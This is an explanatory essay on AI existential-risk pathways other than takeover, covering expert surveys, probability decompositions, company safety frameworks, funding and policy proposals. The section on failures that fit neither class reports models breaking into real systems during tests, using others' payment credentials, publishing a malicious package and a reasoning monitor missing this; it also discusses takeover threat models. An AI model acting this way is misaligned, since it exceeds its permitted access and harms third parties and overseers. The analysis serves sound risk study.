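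The researchers also disagreed strongly, despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of researchers gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The median researcher rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Astral Codex Ten noted that people tended to worry slightly more about risks in their own field, with those in policy more worried about war and misuse and those in technical work more worried about failures of the AI itself.

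The categories overlapped, too. The definition of Part I excluded cases where a takeover also happened, so a society that went wrong by pursuing proxies and then lost control to AI would count only as a takeover. It isn't clear whether a nuclear war that began with an automated false alarm belonged under war, which required deliberate human action, or under "other". Some scenarios that researchers described under "other" were variations on the named ones.

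### Newer surveys and forecasts

Most later surveys don't separate the pathways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting for leaders in existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment had a significant chance, a difference that a combined figure doesn't show. People who attend such a meeting are more likely than most experts to think the danger is serious.

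For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if nobody added new safeguards and then if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures.

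| Risk | Without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition to develop and deploy AI | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts rated competition and misalignment almost equally likely to cause a catastrophe within five years without new safeguards. That result matters less than it seems because the threshold for a catastrophe was low, at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, also lists authoritarian lock-in and continent-wide infrastructure collapse. A society could recover from some of these. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the ratings in different rows of the table come from different people. "Competition" meant a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, which could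 itself end in a takeover. Five years is also too short for most of the gradual scenarios.

In May and June 2026, a separate panel gave forecasts for outcomes of different sizes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The forecasters most often expected a moderate disaster like this to come from cyberattacks or from a form of automation failure in which AI introduces errors into critical infrastructure.

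The estimates fall sharply for larger disasters. The median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. By 2100 the figures are 2% and 10%. The panel did not divide these among takeover, misuse and accident, and a threshold based on deaths leaves out futures where people lose control but survive. The same experts gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two more of the largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That outcome is closer to the concentration of power that Davidson expects than to one where everyone loses control.

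Individual forecasts differ even more. Davidson thinks everyone losing control to well-aligned AI is much less likely than misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. But Kulveit and colleagues quote a forecast that gives a 40% chance of a process between 2030 and 2040 that ends with the last people dying by 2050. In that forecast, the process most likely takes the form of industries being gradually automated until an economy can run entirely without people.

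### Why there is no base rate

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, as insurers do with house fires. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so forecasters have no past cases to count.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that one is unlikely. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 50% a year, there would be about a 6% chance of getting through four years without one. The record is therefore evidence against only very high estimates of the risk. It also comes from a period when people could still do most of their work without AI, and most of these pathways depend on people losing that ability.

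Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and concentrated power, than about risks such as cybercrime, which can be estimated partly from past cases. Prominent researchers also disagree widely about existential risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

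### Building an estimate from steps

A forecaster can instead break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* provides a structure for this but deliberately gives no numbers. It first divides existential outcomes into those that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

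*Q* is the chance that, after a catastrophe, people avoid all of extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. The last term covers gradual disempowerment, which may happen without any disaster. An estimate based only on disasters effectively sets that term to zero.

The equation does not separate takeover from the other pathways, since a takeover could be violent or gradual. Adding up a separate probability for each cause would not work either, because one catastrophe might count under several causes. For example, competition can weaken safeguards, and weak safeguards can let a misaligned system do more damage.

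For the catastrophes, suppose that a serious automated failure has to occur, spread across society, escape correction and become permanent. If the chances are 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, each given that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all four is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2%

These numbers are invented, and multiplying them works only if each is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. People may instead give the average chance of each step across all the futures they can imagine. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one where society keeps backups and people who can work without AI, and one where it depends on AI for nearly everything.

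| Step | Prepared society | Dependent society | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure occurs | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| It spreads | 4% | 36% | 20% |
| It escapes correction | 4% | 36% | 20% |
| It becomes permanent | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| All four | 0.001% | 1.63% | 0.82% |

Each step has the same average probability as before, but the overall risk is four times as high because dependence on AI makes every step more likely at once. Almost all of the risk comes from the case where society depends on AI. If a failure has already spread, that is evidence that we are in that case, so the later steps are then more likely than their averages.

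Correlation can also lower the risk, because a failure that spreads widely is hard to miss, as CrowdStrike's update was. If only 5% of the failures that spread escaped correction, instead of 20%, the first calculation would give 0.05%. The same four averages can therefore give results that differ by a factor of 16. If the gradual branch had a 1% chance, it would be more likely than any of these results.

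Experts have not estimated the probabilities in such a calculation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also splits the risk from AI into four probabilities, but reports no expert estimates for any of them. Estimates for the first steps are the easiest to improve, because outages and other small failures happen often enough to count. There is much less evidence about permanence, which affects the answer just as much.

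### Would the gradual phase be short?

AI systems now plan and act for hours without help, so the pathways without a power-seeking AI may describe only a brief transitional stage. In 2019, a reader commenting on *What failure looks like* argued that such a stage would be unstable. If AI is fairly well aligned, the reader wrote, people will immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as feeds that maximise clicks. If people have already lost the power to do that, they will go on to lose nearly all control of the future.

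Christiano largely agreed that the middle would be short. He expected dangerous AI to arrive not long before technological progress became extremely fast. In the cases that went wrong, he expected machines to take over by force perhaps a year or so after Part I. He accepted that his essay was misleading on this point, especially where it suggested that people would still be drifting along as they spread through the stars. He had focused on Part I because he thought it was the last period in which people could change the outcome. He also thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

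If this is right, many of the disagreements in the surveys are about labels. Forecasters would attribute the same catastrophe to proxies if they looked at its cause, but call it a takeover if they looked at how it ended. A short gradual phase would also leave people few chances to correct course.

But the argument is weaker than it first appears. Another reader objected that a slightly misaligned AI, asked to fix alignment, might aim at the wrong thing, so people would have to be able to check its solutions. The first reader also imagined a lasting mixture in which AI had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI stayed under human control. The argument also gives no reason to expect two of the pathways to end quickly. A correlated failure could happen with AI that never becomes misaligned in the relevant sense, and the owners of obedient AI could keep everyone else out of power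 for a long time.

### Failures that fit neither class

The best-documented recent failures don't clearly belong with either these pathways or an AI takeover. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had to find hidden information on a fictional company's machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

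In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service and used it to publish a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

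This looks partly like power-seeking, because the model planned over many hours and tried to gain money, accounts and access to help with its task. But Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four incidents, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points.

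The incidents also have features of the other pathways. The models pursued a narrow target and ignored harm that the target left out. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so the failures had a shared source. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to the same mistaken conclusion, that the internet was simulated.

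In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless about harm. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly went on attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models' lower rate is some evidence that developers can correct such faults, though Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

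This assessment is a company's judgement of its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. It also leaves out a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

Either an isolated network or a more careful model would have prevented the four break-ins. If a similar failure shut down a hospital system, one forecaster could reasonably count it as an infrastructure accident and another as an early case of humans losing control of AI.

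## Which AI safety programmes address these pathways and which leave them out?

How people classify a failure affects who has to prevent it. The leading AI companies have rules for models that could help someone build a weapon or might work against their operators. They have almost none for a welfare office setting a harmful target, workers losing bargaining power, or a fault shared by many customers' systems. Those harms depend on how organisations use AI as well as what a model can do, so testing a model before release would catch only part of the danger.

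### What the main documents cover

A safety framework is a company's plan for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The fourth concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but it covers only systems with some capacity for subterfuge. It therefore leaves out systems without that capacity, such as a badly chosen pricing program.

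In its policy, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to include the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It also promises to explain in regular risk reports how it chose which threats to assess. It could therefore add gradual disempowerment to those reports without changing its definition, but the policy doesn't require it to.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers three kinds of misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), along with misalignment and automated AI research. It mentions structural risks only as something automated research could make worse. When a model reaches one of the thresholds for automated research, the company plans to guard it more closely against theft and to show that using it is acceptably safe. Neither step would stop firms from replacing their staff with a well-behaved model. A lower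 threshold covers stealth and situational awareness, which are close to what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, so it is designed for a kind of system that these pathways don't require.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.

Other documents have a wider scope. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is a research plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives companies a way to show they comply with EU law. The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews the science for governments. The table shows whether each document sets a threshold, a test or a duty for each of the three families of pathway.

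| Document | Proxy failure | Loss of human influence | Correlated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Tests of the model's own behaviour, but nothing on the targets customers set | None | None |
| OpenAI's framework | None | None | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework | None | Threshold for manipulation by people who misuse a model | None |
| Google DeepMind's research plan | Research on models that game their training, but no duty | Out of scope | Out of scope |
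| EU code of practice | No specific duty | Duty to consider concentrated power and harm to democracy, but no threshold | Duty to consider harm to critical infrastructure, but no threshold |
| International AI Safety Report | Evidence on reliability, but no duty | Evidence on jobs and human autonomy, but no duty | Some evidence on interacting agents, but no duty |

Shah and colleagues sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They define structural risks much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do, but leave these risks out because each would need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't create.

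They also set mistakes aside, because ordinary testing and careful releases should prevent most of them. That is reasonable for a mistake in one system, but less so if models from different companies make the same mistake, as Kim and colleagues found they often do.

The plan does address part of the proxy problem. One of its main proposals is amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. If this succeeds, developers will have less reason to reward work that merely looks good, which was Christiano's concern. But it won't help when a company knowingly asks its AI to maximise engagement.

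### Why capability thresholds miss slow and shared harms

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. A capability must have a plausible route to causing the harm, and tests of the capability must closely reflect the danger. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, people must feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it.

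Gradual disempowerment could meet the last criterion despite being slow, since Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become irreversible. The measurement requirement is harder to meet, because how much influence people lose depends on how many employers and officials hand over their decisions to AI, which a test of the model can't measure. Correlated failure may not count as new, because the CrowdStrike outage did not require AI and Robodebt did not require machine learning.

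These criteria also led OpenAI to drop persuasion, which the first version of its framework had tracked. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society could not be expected to cope by itself with a model able to persuade almost anyone. He also argued that a company should track such dangers long before they arrive. Hackenburg and colleagues' later results on persuasion support this objection. OpenAI has since brought back part of the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which lists harmful manipulation among its four risk areas.

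OpenAI is rewriting its main framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced this in August, after an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still uses the old framework and concludes that Astra had crossed the threshold. The breach and Astra's cyberattack capability both concern what a single model can do, so they give OpenAI little reason to add slower harms to the new version.

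Google DeepMind's framework has a different weakness. When the company decides whether a model's potential for misuse is acceptable, it may take into account that other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, so one more adds little risk. If ten companies reason this way, each can be right about its own release, but nobody is responsible for the combined risk. Kasirzadeh's comparison with greenhouse gases applies here too.

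Competition has also changed Anthropic's policy. Earlier versions committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or in some other cases that also depend on its rivals.

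Critch described this pressure, and Anthropic deserves credit for being open about it. But the policy deals with competition between AI developers, not with the hospitals, banks and ministries that may feel the same pressure to remove people from their decisions.

### How the gaps pass into law

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which excludes any harm that builds up over years.

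The EU code comes closest to covering these pathways. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also look for other risks, and the code lists areas they could consider, including critical infrastructure, economic security, democracy and concentrated power. Under the code, they should also consider whether a harm could cascade or be hard to reverse.

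In practice, each company is the first to assess which extra risks its model poses, and it proposes what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to show how it meets the EU code. The framework's contents page lists risk tiers only for the four compulsory risks.

The code also defines "loss of control" narrowly, as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition would not cover a society that could switch off every model but would starve if it did.

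The International AI Safety Report imposes no duties and makes no policy recommendations. Its first edition, in January 2025, had a section on market concentration and single points of failure, a risk close to correlated failure. The chapter on systemic risks in the 2026 edition covers jobs and human autonomy instead. Reid and colleagues note that the new edition has much more on AI agents and warns that interactions between them bring further risks. The 2026 edition therefore gives governments a better summary of the evidence on human influence than the first did, but discusses shared dependence less prominently.

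### How much attention and money do the pathways get?

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that other researchers have listed, gives a rough measure of how much attention each kind of risk gets. When it began in 2024, 73% of its source documents mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm, a category that includes inequality, concentrated power and pollution. Only about 12% mentioned competitive dynamics, and the repository had no category for risks from interacting AI systems until 2025.

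These counts show that writers often mention harm to society but rarely the competition that might cause it. They don't measure how seriously anyone takes each risk, since a passing mention counts as much as a whole chapter. Attention has grown since then. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, published in October 2026, introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience.

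There seems to be no published total for spending on each pathway, but a few public and charitable funds allow a comparison.

| Fund | Announced | Size | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 2021 | $15 million | Cooperation among AI systems and people |
| UK systemic safety grants | 2024 | £8.5 million | Protecting society and infrastructure from AI risks |
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical research | 2025 | $40 million | Misaligned AI and related technical problems |
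| UK Alignment Project | 2025 | £15 million | Keeping AI under control and aligned |

The first two funds are worth about $26 million and the other two about $60 million. The true gap is probably much wider, because this sample leaves out what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams. But it also leaves out economists and financial regulators who study automation without calling their work AI safety.

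The UK systemic safety programme funded 20 projects in its first round, each with up to £200,000. A grant of that size can pay for a study or a prototype, but not for the years of monitoring that a gradual harm would require.

### Multi-agent safety

The most developed of these research areas studies what happens when many AI systems interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to act together. In conflict, they have different goals, and in collusion they cooperate when people need them to compete, as the pricing algorithms did. The paper also describes seven risk factors, two of which, selection pressures and network effects, correspond closely to Critch's competition and to correlated failure.

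Reid and colleagues turned such ideas into guidance for organisations that use AI agents. What an organisation can do depends on who governs the agents:

- If one insurer runs every agent that processes its claims, it can change or stop any of them.
- If several firms put agents into a shared marketplace, each controls only its own agents, and they need common rules.
- If agents meet on the open internet, nobody is in charge, and safety depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

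They identify who could act on each risk and find that, for some risks, nobody can. Neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close those gaps. Their guidance covers only interactions that involve at least one organisation's agent, and it leaves policy choices to governments.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that general intelligence might first appear as a network of specialised agents. It proposes keeping such agents in controlled markets with audits and reputation systems. This is a serious attempt to deal with interactions between agents, and it shows that a company's research can be broader than the rules it applies before a release.

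So far the field has produced simulations, classifications of failures, and measurements such as the error correlations between language models. It has not produced an accepted test that a model must pass before release, and Reid and colleagues list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the remaining gaps. Most of the work concerns agents that harm each other's users, so it would not detect a problem if the agents cooperated perfectly and people were no longer needed.

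### Measures of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fears of misuse and takeover had motivated most work on existential risk from AI. They called for research on how to protect human influence and estimate its loss, and admitted that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Some relevant data now exists, including the results in *Who's in Charge?* and Anthropic's published figures on how people use Claude. The share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little further input rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. By that November, however, collaborative use was again more common than delegation. Anthropic's figures measure delegation fairly directly, but they cover only one company's customers, and people can easily take back many of the tasks they delegated.

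The most detailed proposal concerns culture. Sahoo wants governments to calculate a Cultural Human Influence Index from four figures:

- how much of what people watch, read and hear was made mainly by humans
- how many decisions about what to promote humans make
- how much people interact with one another rather than with AI
- how diverse AI-made culture is compared with human culture

The index is a weighted average of these four figures, and assemblies of randomly chosen citizens would help set the weights. The effects of AI systems with a large cultural reach would have to be reported every quarter. If any of the four figures fell by more than a set amount within 12 months, regulators would have to investigate, and the organisation using the AI would have to prove it was not at fault.

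A yearly trigger like this could miss the gradual change it is meant to catch. If the limit were 5 percentage points and the share of promotion decisions made by people fell by 4 points a year, that share would drop from 80% to 40% in ten years without triggering a review. A fixed minimum would solve this, but Sahoo proposes one only for diversity. The index is also a proxy, so a company could keep its score high by paying someone to approve every choice its algorithm made. Sahoo has not yet reported any measurements of the index.

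### Taxes on AI use

Most governments rely heavily on taxing work. Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise this way, as a share of the economy:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration) and workers receive 60% of income, the maximum is about 46% of the economy. If the workers' share falls to 30%, the maximum is 26%, and if it falls to 10%, the maximum is below 10%.

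Irwin and colleagues propose replacing some of this revenue with a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge business customers by the token. A government might add 10% to that price. It would collect the tax where people use the AI, so a country with no AI companies would also receive money.

Only the AI provider can see exactly how many tokens a model has used, so it could misreport the number. Irwin and colleagues want the owners of the data centres to check, first by testing the model's reported usage from the outside. If this failed, the owners would apply a standard rate based on average use and, as a last resort, inspect the system itself. Companies that run models on their own machines would be harder to check, a problem Irwin and colleagues leave open.

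A more basic limitation is that the proposal would do little to change an employer's choice between a person and a machine. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt AI that businesses buy as an input. A law firm that replaced its junior staff with AI would then pay no token tax on it, though the tax could still help fund public services. Taxing business use would affect employers' choices more, but it would also tax uses that help people work better.

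Token taxes remain a research proposal. South Korea set a partial precedent in 2017 when it decided to reduce a tax break for companies that invested in automation, but it did not tax robots themselves. A token tax would not solve the problem that Kulveit and colleagues raised about states that depend on AI revenue.

### Is the neglect justified?

AI companies have a good reason to concentrate on what they control. Anthropic can make a model refuse to help with a pathogen, but it can't redesign a country's welfare system or tax law, and many people would object if a private company tried. Shah and colleagues' decision to leave structural risks to others is partly a sensible division of labour.

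However, the companies can do more than their frameworks require. They hold data that nobody else has, as *Who's in Charge?* shows, and could publish how often customers remove human checks or rely on the same model for an essential service. Anthropic already recommends industry-wide safety measures that it admits it cannot achieve alone. It could also recommend measures against correlated failure or the loss of human influence without promising to solve either.

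Other fields already study much of this. Economists measured the effect of pricing software at German petrol stations, statistical agencies track the labour share, and central banks are testing how AI traders behave together. A new programme inside an AI company might only duplicate their work, and do it less well. This argument is strongest for correlated failure in finance, where regulators have the expertise and the power to act.

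Governance is weaker where responsibility is divided. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on changes in areas such as the economy and the military happening together, but a competition authority examines prices and has no reason to ask whether the army still needs soldiers. Sahoo argues that culture is the least governed area because policymakers treat it as secondary to jobs and safety.

Economists' general optimism about technology is also compatible with long periods of harm. Irwin and colleagues cite Britain between 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated. New jobs eventually came, but many people spent their whole working lives waiting for the benefits.

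The remaining argument for neglecting these pathways is that takeover is more urgent. A takeover might leave no second chance, whereas people would have time to react to slow harms. Christiano also expected the gradual phase to be short. If he was right, researchers who moved from alignment to cultural indexes might be preparing for a situation that never occurs.

Even if takeover is the larger risk, it may not warrant nearly all the effort. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a risk removes a fixed fraction of the original risk, and that this fraction is the same for takeover and the gradual pathways. The best split is then proportional to the size of the risks. Davidson guesses that everyone losing control to well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, so on his figures the gradual pathway would get about 9% of the money. On the average answers in the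 2020 survey, which were 18% for Part I and 16% for each of the two takeover scenarios, it would get about 36%.

A given amount of money probably doesn't reduce the risk of an AI takeover and the risk of a catastrophe without AI agency equally, and it could do more for either one. Alignment researchers can test today's models, but nobody knows how to run an experiment on a whole civilisation. Some of the cheapest measures help with both dangers. For example, hospitals that can operate without AI would be safer in an accidental outage and in a takeover.

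Some of this work also has to start before the harm is obvious. Training people to run essential services without AI takes years and requires teachers who still have the skills. If governments begin measuring human influence only after people have lost much of it, they will have no earlier figures for comparison.
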